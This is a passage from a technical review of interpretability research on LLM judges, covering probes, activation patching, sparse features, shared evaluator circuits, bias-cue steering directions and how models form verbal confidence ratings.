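| Benchmark | Length alone | Verdict | Verdict averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
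| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

The probe gains more over the verdict on datasets where length alone better predicts the human labels, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Where length is uninformative, the probe outperforms the averaged verdict by at most about four percentage points, and on HH-RLHF it does worse.

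Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that probes help when surface features distort the judge's output. But the results would look much the same if the probes had mostly learned how length relates to the labels on each benchmark. On RewardBench 2, surface features alone predicted 98% of the labels, and after the researchers removed those features, the probes beat a shuffled-label baseline by only 8.6 points. The probes also failed to transfer between benchmarks. Accuracy fell by 29 points when a probe trained on LLMBar was applied to RewardBench 2, which is hard to explain if the probe was detecting quality in general.

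The study also included two sets of human ratings of single answers in Indian languages, which the judges scored against a rubric. The researchers predicted that probes would not help, because length can't bias a comparison when there is only one answer, and the probes did not help. But this is a weak test, because the judges' own scores had almost no correlation with the human ones (−0.006 and 0.013). The judges may have had no useful assessment to find, or the 80 ratings in each set may have been too few or too inconsistent to reveal one.

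### Editing the judges' activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram also edited the activations of 41 of the judges. They ran each judge on a pair of answers in both orders and copied the residual stream at the last position from one run into the other. They tried this at ten depths, with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and recorded the earliest depth at which the verdict changed for most pairs.

Patching could change the verdict at a median depth of 0.58 of the way through the network. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding step early, first gave the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91. In a model with 40 layers, these depths are around layers 23 and 36. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, patching could change the verdict at an earlier layer than the one where the lens first gave it. The middle layers therefore seem to hold information that decides the verdict, in a form that later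 layers can use but that does not yet favour the verdict's output token.

The patch copies everything at that position, so it does not show what information the verdict depends on. Patching would change nothing in a judge that always picked the first answer, because its verdict would be the same in both runs. But a judge that always picked the longer answer would produce the same patching result as one that compared quality. The depth at which the decision forms may also be specific to comparisons, because it formed in the last tenth of the network when judges scored single answers against a rubric.

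Other edits located some of the judges' biases. Switching off a small set of attention heads reduced position bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. The effect of removing a component correlated only weakly (0.31) with its direct contribution to the verdict's logits, because most of the effect passed through other components.

The researchers also found a direction in the residual stream that encoded length. Removing it changed the judges' length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight preference for shorter answers, but left their agreement with human labels unchanged. If the length bias had been overriding sound assessments, removing it should have improved agreement.

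### Sparse features in ratings of summaries

Haldar and colleagues studied single ratings from judges whose scores were usually informative. The judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The researchers compared these scores with the median rating of three experts.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each may respond to several unrelated things. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. At layer 53 of Gemma's 62 layers, the dictionary had 16,384 features, but no more than 152 were ever active just before the rating for any one criterion. The researchers kept the features that were active disproportionately often on summaries the experts had rated well or on summaries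 they had rated badly. This left 42 to 87 features per criterion for Gemma, compared with 2 to 5 when they shuffled the expert ratings.

They then fitted one probe per criterion to these features. The table shows agreement with the experts on the 320 test summaries, where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance level, and negative values mean systematic disagreement.

| Criterion | Gemma's score | Gemma probe | Qwen's score | Qwen probe |
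|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.681 | 0.590 | 0.683 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.557 | 0.532 | 0.694 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | 0.558 | −0.106 | 0.600 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.538 | 0.521 | 0.592 |

The probes beat the stated scores in seven of the eight cases, although the differences for relevance were within the margin of error. The exception was consistency for Gemma, where the stated scores were better. Probes trained on all 5,376 of Gemma's activations did about as well as those trained on the sparse features. A probe given only 13 surface features of the summaries, such as length and repeated phrases, never got above 0.138.

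The largest improvement, for fluency, is less impressive than it looks. The experts gave 86% of the summaries a 5, and Gemma usually gave lower scores. Gemma's scores may have been low partly because the rubric penalized capitalization errors and the summaries were all in lower case. Its expected ratings still had a modest positive correlation with the experts' ratings, so its scores were mostly too low rather than in the wrong order.

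The researchers checked how much of the gain came from learning the experts' scale. They fitted a probe to only Gemma's probabilities for the five digits, and its agreement on fluency was 0.380. About four-fifths of the rise from −0.419 to 0.558 therefore did not require the activations. The remaining gap of 0.178 is better evidence than the full rise that the activations contained information the output did not. The evidence is about as good for coherence, where the probe on digit probabilities reached 0.511 and the sparse features reached 0.681.

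The researchers' data split is a weakness because it put summaries of the same article, and summaries by the same system, in both the training and test sets. The 1,600 summaries came from 16 systems that each summarized the same 100 articles. The shared articles probably mattered little, since differences between articles explained almost none of the variation in expert ratings. But differences between systems explained up to 31% of it, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting a system's style and predicting that system's usual rating.

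Haldar and colleagues reply that such a probe would predict all four criteria about equally well, but features selected for one criterion predicted it better than features pooled from all four. This isn't conclusive, because a probe could learn that a system is reliably fluent but often inaccurate. It would be better to test the probe on systems left out of its training set.

It is also unclear what the features represent. Neuronpedia, a website that catalogues such features, had descriptions for 113 of the 140 that the researchers selected in Gemma. The largest recognizable groups concerned numbers (36 features) and code (21), and few descriptions related to good writing. A small language model wrote these descriptions from the general web text that activated each feature most strongly, so they may not describe what a feature does when Gemma rates a summary.

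Features for numbers are also unsurprising just before the model prints a digit. Some had descriptions such as "ratings and scores" and may encode the score Gemma is about to give. If so, a probe that uses them is partly reading Gemma's own rating at a finer resolution than the printed digit. This would still be informative, but it would not reveal a separate assessment behind the score.

Gemma and Qwen may also be unusual in how much information their scores left out. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach and colleagues found that whether probes did better than expected ratings depended on the judge model. For Qwen3 14B, whose probabilities were poorly calibrated, the expected rating picked the preferred answer in 64% of pairs and a probe in 78%. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, both figures were about 80%, but its expected rating correlated better than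 its probes with reference ratings of single answers (0.59 against about 0.47). The researchers suggest that training the probes to separate good answers from bad ones pushed the probes' scores towards the extremes.

### Does the probe do the judging?

Suppose a program lists the pieces, pawns and legal moves in a chess position but doesn't evaluate the position. A probe trained on these lists and the results of the games could learn that a queen is worth about nine pawns, and then predict the winner of new games fairly well. The probe, rather than the program, would be evaluating the position. Similarly, a judge's activations might represent a summary's length, subject and grammatical errors without combining them into a judgment of quality, and a probe trained on expert ratings could learn to weigh them as the experts do.

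Using a simple probe only partly answers this objection. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) recommends compressing the activations to make probes even smaller, which helps keep them from memorizing their training data. But Shannon's chess formula is a weighted sum, which is what a linear probe computes, so even a very simple probe can do heuristic scoring if the activations contain the right inputs.

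In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked four small models, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters, to rate solutions to mathematics and science problems for qualities such as logic and fluency. The models' own ratings were poor, but probes on their activations came much closer to the ratings of DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model. They infer that evaluating an answer takes less capacity than generating one. But the small models may have only registered relevant features of the solutions, and the probes may have learned how to combine them from DeepSeek-V3's ratings. This is more of a worry here because the candidate probes included small neural networks.

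Mukherjee and Sitaram fitted probes on the full residual stream and, as a stricter test, one that received only a single number from each layer, showing which answer the logit lens favoured there. With so little input, this probe could not build a judgement from raw facts about grammar or subject. It was right in 75.8% of the adversarial LLMBar pairs, and in 61.0% after they removed the surface features.

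However, the lens on its own tended to give the wrong verdict at every depth on these pairs, and averaging it over all the layers gave only 46.1%. So later layers were not spoiling a good verdict from a middle layer, at least not one the lens could read. The probe had to learn from the human labels how to weight the layers to get the right answer.

Researchers can answer the objection more directly by relying less on human labels. Girrbach and colleagues trained some probes without labels for individual answers, teaching them only to separate the answers of strong models from those of weak ones. These probes were about as accurate as probes trained on labelled preferences. But their training data still contained information about quality, since stronger models generally write better answers.

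In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a model two texts and a statement that the better one was Choice 1, then the same texts with a statement that it was Choice 2. They subtracted the activations at the final token of one prompt from those of the other, which cancels most of what the prompts have in common. After also removing the average difference between the words "1" and "2", they took the direction along which the remaining differences varied most. Finding this direction requires no information about which text people prefer, but researchers must still determine which end of it means "better".

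These label-free probes matched human preferences more closely than the models' own answers did in all but one of the cases tested, across four model families. They also carried over between tasks. With Llama 3.1 70B, a probe derived from news summaries picked the sensible ending for short stories with an F1 score of 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on human ratings of the same summaries.

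The label-free probes from different datasets mostly pointed in similar directions, while the probes trained on labels pointed in nearly unrelated ones. This suggests that labelled probes learn part of the judgement from their labels, which supports the objection. It also suggests that the models have a preference of their own, because probes trained without the experts' labels can't learn the experts' standards.

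This evidence concerns comparisons, and the probe reads the activations after the prompt has stated a choice. Maiya and colleagues point out that their direction may reflect whether the model classifies a statement it has just read as correct, which could differ from what it uses to reach a verdict. Even so, the model can't classify "Choice 1" as the right or wrong answer without responding to some difference between the texts.

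### What decodability supports

A successful probe with good controls is evidence against the extreme version of the rival hypothesis, that nothing inside the model varies with the quality of the text. The remaining 68.6% on LLMBar and the coherence results for Gemma and Qwen suggest that judges' activations reflect more than length and formatting, and sometimes more than their scores do. This supports one requirement for computing a score, that the model be sensitive to relevant features. It does not establish that the model combines those features into a graded quantity, because the probe may be what combines them.

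A failed probe is also weak evidence that the model has made no assessment. The assessment may be encoded at an earlier position or in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or there may be too few human ratings to find it, as with the short answers in the English test.

Someone who only wants better scores may not care whether the judge or the probe does the evaluating. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a small model on preferences labelled by a judge's verdicts, and it then agreed with human labels in 46.3% of 80 LLMBar test pairs. With labels from a probe, the figure was 78.7%. (The shorter answer usually wins on this benchmark, so much of the improvement may again come from length.)

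Two of these studies also edited activations along the directions they found. Maiya and colleagues removed their probes' directions from the last token's activations at every layer while five models compared answers. The models' F1 scores changed by between −0.01 and 0.03, whether or not the probes had used labels. The models may have had the same information in other directions, or they may never have relied on these. Huang and colleagues pushed a model's activations along the direction for grammar while it scored an essay with bad grammar. This moved the score hardly any more than pushing them along the direction for vocabulary did, although a probe-like comparison could distinguish the two directions in the longer tasks.

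## Changing activations to find what sets a rating

Removing a probe's direction from a judge's activations often leaves the judge's verdicts unchanged, so the judge may not rely on a direction even if it predicts human ratings. Patching starts instead from the judge's own ratings. Researchers choose two inputs that the judge rates differently, copy activations from the first run into the second, and look for those that make the judge give the second input the first input's rating.

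### How much of the rating comes back

Suppose a judge gives a summary an expected rating of 4.2, but only 3.2 after a researcher inserts an error. Researchers call the first version clean and the second corrupted. If copying one component's output from the clean run into the corrupted one raises the expected rating to 3.9, the normalized effect of this patch is

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (3.9 − 3.2) / (4.2 − 3.2) = 0.7

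so the patch has restored 70% of the difference. An effect of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it restored the clean rating completely. A negative effect means that it moved the rating further from the clean one.

The formula works for any behaviour that researchers can express as a number. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) applies it to a model's tendency to start a citation, measured as the difference between the logits of an opening bracket and a full stop. For a judge, the number can be the expected rating or the difference between the logits of two rating tokens.

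The measure becomes unreliable when the two ratings are close. If they are 4.00 and 3.98, a patch that raises the rating by 0.05 has an effect of 2.5. Researchers therefore discard pairs whose ratings hardly differ, so their results describe only pairs that the judge rated clearly differently.

A high normalized effect also shows only that a component carries some difference between the two inputs, which may be length rather than quality. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, notes that patching is most informative when the inputs differ in a controlled way. It also sets a strict standard for identifying a circuit, the set of components and connections that produces a behaviour. Patching the circuit should restore the behaviour, ablating it should destroy the behaviour, a simpler replacement should preserve the behaviour, and the effect should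 carry over to new examples.

### One error in a summary

In *Beyond Scores*, Himil Vasava and Ming Jiang ask whether a judge identifies the specific defect in a summary or produces a typical rating "without engaging the underlying error". They had GPT-4o insert one error into each of a large set of news summaries and record which tokens it had changed. Four kinds of error spoiled the writing: a wrong preposition, a wrong tense, a misspelling, or words or clauses in the wrong order. The other four changed the content: a different name, a different number or date, a pronoun that referred to the wrong thing, or a reversed meaning. Two 32-layer models trained for evaluation, Themis (based on Llama 3 8B) and Prometheus (based on Mistral 7B), rated both versions of each summary from 1 to 5.

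The researchers first patched the six tokens starting at the error. In the first few layers, restoring the multilayer perceptron's output at the changed word had a clear effect, and restoring it at the following words had almost none. They conclude that early layers register the error. But this result was close to guaranteed, because "Paris" and "London" have different vectors from the start, and restoring the early activations at that position largely undoes the edit. Also, "London" is an error only because the article says "Paris", so the judge has to compare the two words to detect it.

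In the attention results, the effect of a wrong preposition spread over the next two or three words in layers 0 to 10, as one would expect if the judge were checking the surrounding grammar. With a wrong name or number, the effect stayed at the changed word and appeared in the middle layers, where the judge could be retrieving the correct fact from the article. However, the patches show where information arrived but don't identify its source.

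Vasava and Jiang then patched only the last position, where the rating appears. In Themis, attention mattered there mainly in layers 13 to 15, which seem to carry information about the error to that position. Most of the remaining effect came from the multilayer perceptrons. Restoring the output of a single one had an average effect of 0.151 from layer 15 upwards, but only 0.010 below it. The logit lens gave the five rating tokens almost no probability until about layer 22. Their probability then rose steeply around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. In each model, the rise came at the same depth for all eight kinds of error and for one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

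The rating becomes readable as a digit at layer 26, but earlier layers may determine it, as they seemed to in most of the judges that Mukherjee and Sitaram patched.

The ratings also depended on the kind of error. Themis typically gave a 2 for a wrong name or a reversed meaning, a 4 for a wrong tense, and a 3 for the other errors. A sensible editor would also object more to a false statement than to a wrong tense. The pattern is some evidence that Themis grades errors by severity, since a model that only detected whether something was wrong would not be expected to rate them differently.

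Prometheus made a similar distinction, but less sharply. A rating of 5 kept some of its probability throughout the later layers, even for summaries the model marked down. This fits the preference for high numbers that Asato and colleagues found when they asked a Prometheus model for random numbers. A preference for certain numbers and a real response to an error can apparently both contribute to the same rating.

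Vasava and Jiang also tested Llama 3 8B without the extra training that produced Themis. It already had most of the same structure. Attention carried information to the last position at about the same depth, the upper layers had effects of similar size, and the rating became readable at layer 28 instead of 26. The main difference was that the lower multilayer perceptrons had more effect at the last position, averaging 0.056 compared with 0.010 in Themis. Training the model as a judge therefore seems to have refined a structure that pretraining had already produced.

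This is only weak evidence that models learn to score as a by-product of learning to predict text, because any task that depends on earlier text requires a model to move information to the last position and turn it into a token. The study did not compare the judges' route with the route for a task that involves no evaluation, such as copying a name from the article.

The selection of pairs matters more, because the researchers analysed only pairs whose rating changed. For the patches around the error, they required the expected rating to move by at least 0.05. Only 25% to 40% of the pairs with writing errors and 50% to 70% of those with content errors met this threshold, so in most summaries with a misspelling or a wrong preposition, the error hardly affected the rating. A change in either direction counted, so a pair could also qualify if the judge rated the version with the error higher.

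The edits included no harmless ones, such as replacing a word with a synonym. A judge that marked down every unexpected word would lower its ratings for many of these errors, perhaps through the same internal process, but it would also mark down a correct but unusual name. The study does rule out scoring by length, because the two versions of a summary were nearly the same length and such a judge would have rated them nearly the same.

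### A shared evaluator

Feldhus and colleagues looked for a circuit that evaluates text whatever form the answer takes. They tested two sizes of Gemma 3, two of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B. The models rated the grammar of a sentence, the logical consistency of two statements, the similarity of two sentences, the helpfulness of a response and the positivity of a Yelp review. For each task, the researchers paired good and bad examples with the same number of tokens, such as a five-star and a one-star review. The texts in a pair can differ in nearly every word, so the pairs are much less controlled than Vasava and Jiang's.

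For the grammar task alone, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma has about 1.46 million candidate connections between components, too many to patch one at a time, so the researchers estimated each connection's effect. They took the difference between the sending component's activations in the two runs and multiplied it by the gradient, which measures how quickly the expected rating changes as the receiving component's input changes. If the activation is 0.2 higher in the clean run and the expected rating rises by 1.5 for each unit of input, the estimated effect is 0.3. A single backward pass gives all the gradients. Because this method is a linear approximation, the researchers then restored the top-ranked connections and measured the normalized effect directly.

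In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in rating, while restoring random connections recovered almost none. For logical consistency in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, 25 connections recovered 96%. Two of the four exceptions were the same model's circuits for helpfulness and review positivity, which recovered almost nothing. The other two were Llama's circuits for logical consistency, where recovery rose more slowly, and for review positivity, where it peaked at about 40%.

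These figures do not show that 200 connections can rate a text on their own, because the rest of the model is still running and the restored connections supply only what differs between the two inputs. Those connections may also carry a judgment that earlier components already formed. In the extreme case, copying the final vector at the last position would restore the rating with a single patch, without showing how the judge arrived at it. In the larger Gemma, five connections were enough for helpfulness, which the researchers attribute to the importance of a few connections deep in the network.

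Feldhus and colleagues traced a second circuit for each task to separate evaluation from output, using the same texts but asking for a yes or no (or another verbal label) instead of a number. They call the part shared by the two circuits the latent evaluator, and the parts found in only one of them task formatters. For grammar in the smaller Gemma, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed were shared, 9 belonged only to the rating circuit and 5 only to the yes/no circuit. In this model, the circuits for any two tasks shared about half of their components or more, and rewording the instruction changed a circuit about as much as tracing it on different examples did.

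Sharing a component is weaker evidence than the word "evaluator" suggests. Both circuits have to read the same text, so they will share components that encode it, whether or not those components assess its quality. The three shared heads are in Gemma's last three layers, and they mainly move information from the end of the question to the position where the answer appears. They could be delivering a judgment that other components formed. (Another search method also selected a partly different set of connections.)

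### Moving a judgment from one format to another

If the shared components hold a judgment that does not depend on the answer format, that judgment should be transferable between formats. Feldhus and colleagues recorded the evaluator's activations while a model gave a high rating to a good example, then inserted those activations while the same model answered the yes/no question about a bad one. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the verdict changed to the positive label. An asterisk marks a figure based on 26 pairs or fewer.

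| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 14.9 | 0.0 | 25.0* |
| Consistency | 99.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 4.2 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | 50.0 | 96.8 | – |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Helpfulness | 100.0 | 41.2 | 7.7* | 5.3* | 22.2* |

The results from the smaller Qwen are the best evidence for a shared evaluator. At least 99% of its verdicts changed on consistency, similarity and helpfulness, and it never output "5", so the researchers had not simply transferred a digit. But they had copied all the activations at the shared components from a run on a different, better text. Later layers may have received a representation of that text and computed the verdict from it, rather than receiving a finished verdict.

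In most of the other cases, few verdicts changed. Feldhus and colleagues argue that the judgment was present but the formatter did not turn it into the new answer. One of their reasons is that the consistency task has three labels (entailment, contradiction and neutral), so the added support may be split among them. The logit lens gave some evidence for this in the larger Gemma, where the late components spread probability fairly evenly over the three labels for consistency but concentrated it on one label for similarity.

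However, nearly all of the smaller Qwen's verdicts changed on the task with three labels, and none of the larger Gemma's changed on grammar, which has two labels. The researchers also suggest that formatters become more selective in larger models, because fewer verdicts on reviews and helpfulness changed in the larger Qwen than in the smaller one. The Gemma results add little support. On reviews, 0.0% of verdicts changed in the smaller model and 1.1% in the larger, and on helpfulness both percentages come from very few pairs.

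The rival explanation is that the evaluation itself depends partly on the format. A model might represent quality differently when asked for a number than when asked for a yes or no. The researchers concede that a failed transfer could mean this, but they reject this explanation partly because of the steering results. I think those results, read closely, fit it rather well.

The researchers made steering vectors from the evaluator's activations for good and bad examples and added them at double strength. A vector from the grammar task raised the smaller Qwen's average consistency rating from 2.75 to 4.94. The vector's direction mattered, since random vectors of the same length lowered the smaller Gemma's average rating in all 20 runs across two pairs of tasks. But steering between formats failed, even within a single task. With a vector from yes/no questions about similarity, the larger Qwen's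 similarity ratings rose only from 2.94 to 3.01, the larger Gemma's stayed at about 3.7, and the smaller Qwen's fell from 2.86 to 2.08.

Feldhus and colleagues attribute this failure to the formatter too. But the rating formatter had responded strongly to vectors from other rating tasks. If the evaluator represented quality the same way for both formats, a vector from yes/no questions about similarity should have worked at least as well as one from ratings of grammar. The pattern also raises a doubt about the successful steering. A vector that separates texts rated 5 from texts rated 1 may partly encode "give a high number" instead of "this is good". Such a vector would work across rating tasks but not across formats.

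The researchers also inserted activations from a positive yes/no verdict into a rating prompt. In 22 of the 24 cases, the printed rating rose to 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of pairs. They had predicted this because five digits compete for the added probability. But steering had brought ratings close to 5 with the same five digits available. The expected rating would also still rise if the added probability were split between 4 and 5, yet in most cases it moved very little. In the smaller Qwen, where transfer in the other direction had worked well, the expected rating rose by 0.19 for similarity and fell by 0.64 for grammar.

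If the formatter distorts a sound judgment, reading the judgment before it reaches the formatter should also give better scores. The researchers tried this with one direction in one attention head, which they had found without human labels. They compared both this reading and the model's ordinary expected rating with human ratings, for three tasks in each of the five models. The expected rating agreed better with the human ratings in 13 of the 15 comparisons, and both exceptions were in Llama. Haldar and colleagues' probes usually did better than the printed scores, but those probes had learned from expert ratings. One direction in one head may also miss much of what the evaluator represents.

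The smaller Qwen probably does have a largely shared evaluation, at least when information moves from ratings to verdicts. For the other models, a partly shared evaluation fits the evidence at least as well as a shared one with unreliable formatters. A better way of reading out the score would be enough to repair an inconsistent judge if only the formatter were at fault, but not if asking for a number changed the evaluation.

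### Removing the evaluator

A part of the network that specializes in judging should matter more for ratings than for other abilities. Feldhus and colleagues removed the evaluator by setting the output of every shared component to zero, then gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic knowledge, and two sets of factual yes/no or true/false questions. As a control, they removed random sets with the same numbers of attention heads and multilayer perceptrons. In four of the five models, removing the evaluator lowered accuracy less than removing a random set did on every test but one. For example, the smaller Qwen's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48% without the evaluator, and to about 20% without the random components.

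A fall of 30 percentage points is still large. The random components could also come from anywhere outside the evaluator, including early layers that everything later depends on, so this control may make the evaluator look more specialized than it is.

The evidence that judging collapses comes from a different kind of ablation, in which the researchers replaced the signals on the evaluator's connections one after another with values from the corrupted input, instead of setting components to zero. Ratings held up at first and then collapsed. But the researchers had chosen these connections because they carried the difference between the clean and corrupted inputs, so replacing enough of them was bound to remove that difference. A direct test of specialization would apply the same ablation to both judging and factual questions.

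The 12-billion-parameter Gemma was the exception. Removing its evaluator reduced accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while removing random components reduced it to 56%. Removing only the three shared attention heads reduced accuracy to 63%, while removing three random heads had no effect.

One possible reason is that choosing the best of several answers is a kind of evaluation. In line with this, removing the three heads did not affect how well the model completed statements such as "The capital of X is", where it has no answers to compare. But it also hardly affected accuracy on true-or-false claims, which do require a judgment. Removing the whole evaluator, including its multilayer perceptrons, reduced recall of facts like capitals in both Gemma models, by 13 and 16 percentage points more than the random control did.

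This overlap is consistent with the view that Gemma evaluates. A judge needs medical knowledge to rate a medical answer, and the standard for computing a score does not require a part of the network that does only that. But the overlap means that a developer could not remove or replace Gemma's evaluator without damaging other abilities.

### Computing a score from the wrong features

Most of these experiments would give the same results for a judge that weighed the wrong things. A model that rated reviews by counting enthusiastic words would still have a circuit for its ratings, and restoring that circuit would restore them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied such errors directly in *Inside the Unfair Judge* by changing features that should not affect a score, without changing the answer's content.

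Seven language models scored answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with and without seven kinds of cue, including length, tone, citations and remarks about the author. One cue was a claim that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Another was a note attributing the answer to "an extremist". Unfavourable cues lowered every model's average score, by amounts ranging from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues had much less effect.

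The note about unhelpful reviews had the largest effect on Llama 3.1 8B, whose average score fell from 5.84 to 4.28. A note saying that 92% of reviewers had found the answer helpful also lowered the average, to 5.38. The first drop could be defended, since other people's opinions are some evidence of quality, but a judge that treated the reviews as evidence should have raised its scores after the second note.

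To find out how a cue changes the score, the researchers compared the activations at the last position with and without it. They used only pairs in which the cue moved the score by at least two points, and they summarized the differences as a single direction for each kind of cue. They then added each direction to the activations for answers without the cue. The table shows the average shift in Llama's scores from the cue's own direction, from directions for other cues, and from random directions of the same length.

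| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Directions for other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers' opinions | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| The author's social identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Remarks about revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Pushing the activations equally hard in random directions did not produce these shifts, so the strength of the push alone does not explain them. Pushing along another cue's direction had about 40% to 45% of the effect of pushing along the matching one. Each direction seems to combine something specific to its cue with something the cues share, which may be a tendency towards lower scores.

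Subtracting a direction had the opposite effect. For the three cues the researchers report in most detail, doing this for answers with an unfavourable cue removed 52% to 62% of the gap between the scores with and without the cue.

These directions are influential in the sense used here, but the experiments do not show how much the judge ordinarily uses them. Xu and colleagues chose the strongest push that still produced valid scores and kept the answers in roughly the right order. For reviewers' opinions, this shifted scores by 3.43 points, about twice as much as the note itself did. Subtracting the direction comes closer to testing whether the judge uses it, because the cue is present, but anything that raised the scores would also have narrowed the gap. The researchers therefore claim only that the directions are sufficient to control the bias, not that they are the judge's only or natural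 pathway.

The cues lowered the scores and also changed the order of the answers. With the note about unhelpful reviews, the rank correlation between Llama's new scores and its original ones was only 0.51. A user comparing answers that all carried this note could not correct for it by adding a point or two to each score, because that would leave the order unchanged.

Such a judge can meet the causal part of the standard while failing the requirement to weigh relevant features. Its activations shift in response to the note, and shifting them further lowers the score further, but the note has no bearing on whether the answer is correct. The same judge may also respond to real errors, as Themis and Prometheus did, so its score would reflect both influences. Locating the components behind a score is not enough to separate the two. Researchers also have to change a text's quality and its surface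 features independently, and compare how each change affects the judge's activations and score.

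## How models rate their confidence in their own answers

An answer to a trivia question is either right or wrong, so researchers can check a model's confidence in it against the facts. This makes verbal confidence a useful test of whether a number the model states comes from an evaluation.

Suppose a model correctly answers that a hare's nest is called a "form", then says it is 90% confident. The 90% may be a conventional phrase. People usually sound sure of their answers, so a model could write "90%" after any answer, much as a number prior can lead it to give any summary a 4. The model may instead be reporting the probabilities it gave to the tokens of its answer while writing it. If "form" had a probability of 0.9, the model could give a high rating without assessing the answer further. Or the model may evaluate the finished answer separately, for example by assessing how well it fits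 the question, and report the result.

Much of this research goes back to Kadavath and colleagues' *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that the probabilities models give to the options in multiple-choice and yes/no questions are well calibrated, meaning that options given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. They also used probes to estimate P(IK), the probability that a model knows the answer. But most companies don't let users see a model's token probabilities, so users ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

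### Measuring confidence

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a model gets 45 of 60 answers right at a stated confidence of 90%, and 20 of 40 right at 60%, the gaps are 0.15 and 0.10, and the ECE is (0.6 × 0.15) + (0.4 × 0.10) = 0.13.

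A model can have a low ECE even if its ratings don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. If it is right 75% of the time and always gives a rating of 75%, its ECE is 0, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. AUROC measures how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

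Both measures compare confidence with the facts. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes them from faithful calibration, which is how well the confidence a model expresses matches its internal confidence. A model that learned something false from its training text could accurately express its high internal confidence and still be wrong.

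### A signal just after the answer

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied when a confidence rating forms in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* They work at Google DeepMind, which develops Gemma 3 27B, the main model they tested. Their prompt gave Gemma a question from the factual question set TriviaQA and the answer Gemma had given earlier. After a line break, the prompt listed ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain" and ended with "Confidence:". The instructions ruled out written reasoning.

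Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so the activations at the line break cannot depend on the request for a rating that follows it. If Gemma computes its confidence only when asked, there should be no confidence signal at the line break, and the activations at the final colon should draw directly on the question and the answer. If Gemma computes its confidence earlier and retrieves it from the line break, editing the activations there should change the rating.

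The researchers first tried steering Gemma with a vector. They computed it by subtracting Gemma's average activations on 25 answers it had rated "No chance" from those on 25 it had rated "Almost certain". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector reflects stated confidence rather than correctness. Adding the vector at the line break raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them, with the largest effects in layers 21 to 25 of 62. At the final colon, steering worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break or at the first token of the answer.

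In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the answer's token vectors with averages from other questions, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activations one position and one layer at a time. At layer 25, restoring the line break recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token recovered none. Restoring the final colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, but this was inevitable because the model produces the rating directly from that position.

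Ablation gave a similar result. Replacing the activations at the line break with their average over 100 other questions partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly around layer 25. Doing the same at the next token had no effect.

These edits could work because the line break carries the content of the answer and not a confidence signal. To test this, the researchers swapped the line break's activations between questions. Gemma's rating fell when a question it had rated with high confidence received activations from a low-confidence question, and rose in the reverse swap. Swaps between questions with similar ratings had much smaller effects, even though they also brought in content from a different question. However, a swap moves everything stored at that position, so some of the change could come from a property that goes with low confidence, such as an obscure subject.

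Finally, the researchers blocked attention between chosen positions, using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its attention to an irrelevant token. Blocking its attention to the line break changed up to 21%, mostly when the block was in layers 30 to 36. Blocking attention from the line break to the answer in layers 22 to 28 changed about 20%. The signal seems to pass from the answer to the line break, and then to the final colon.

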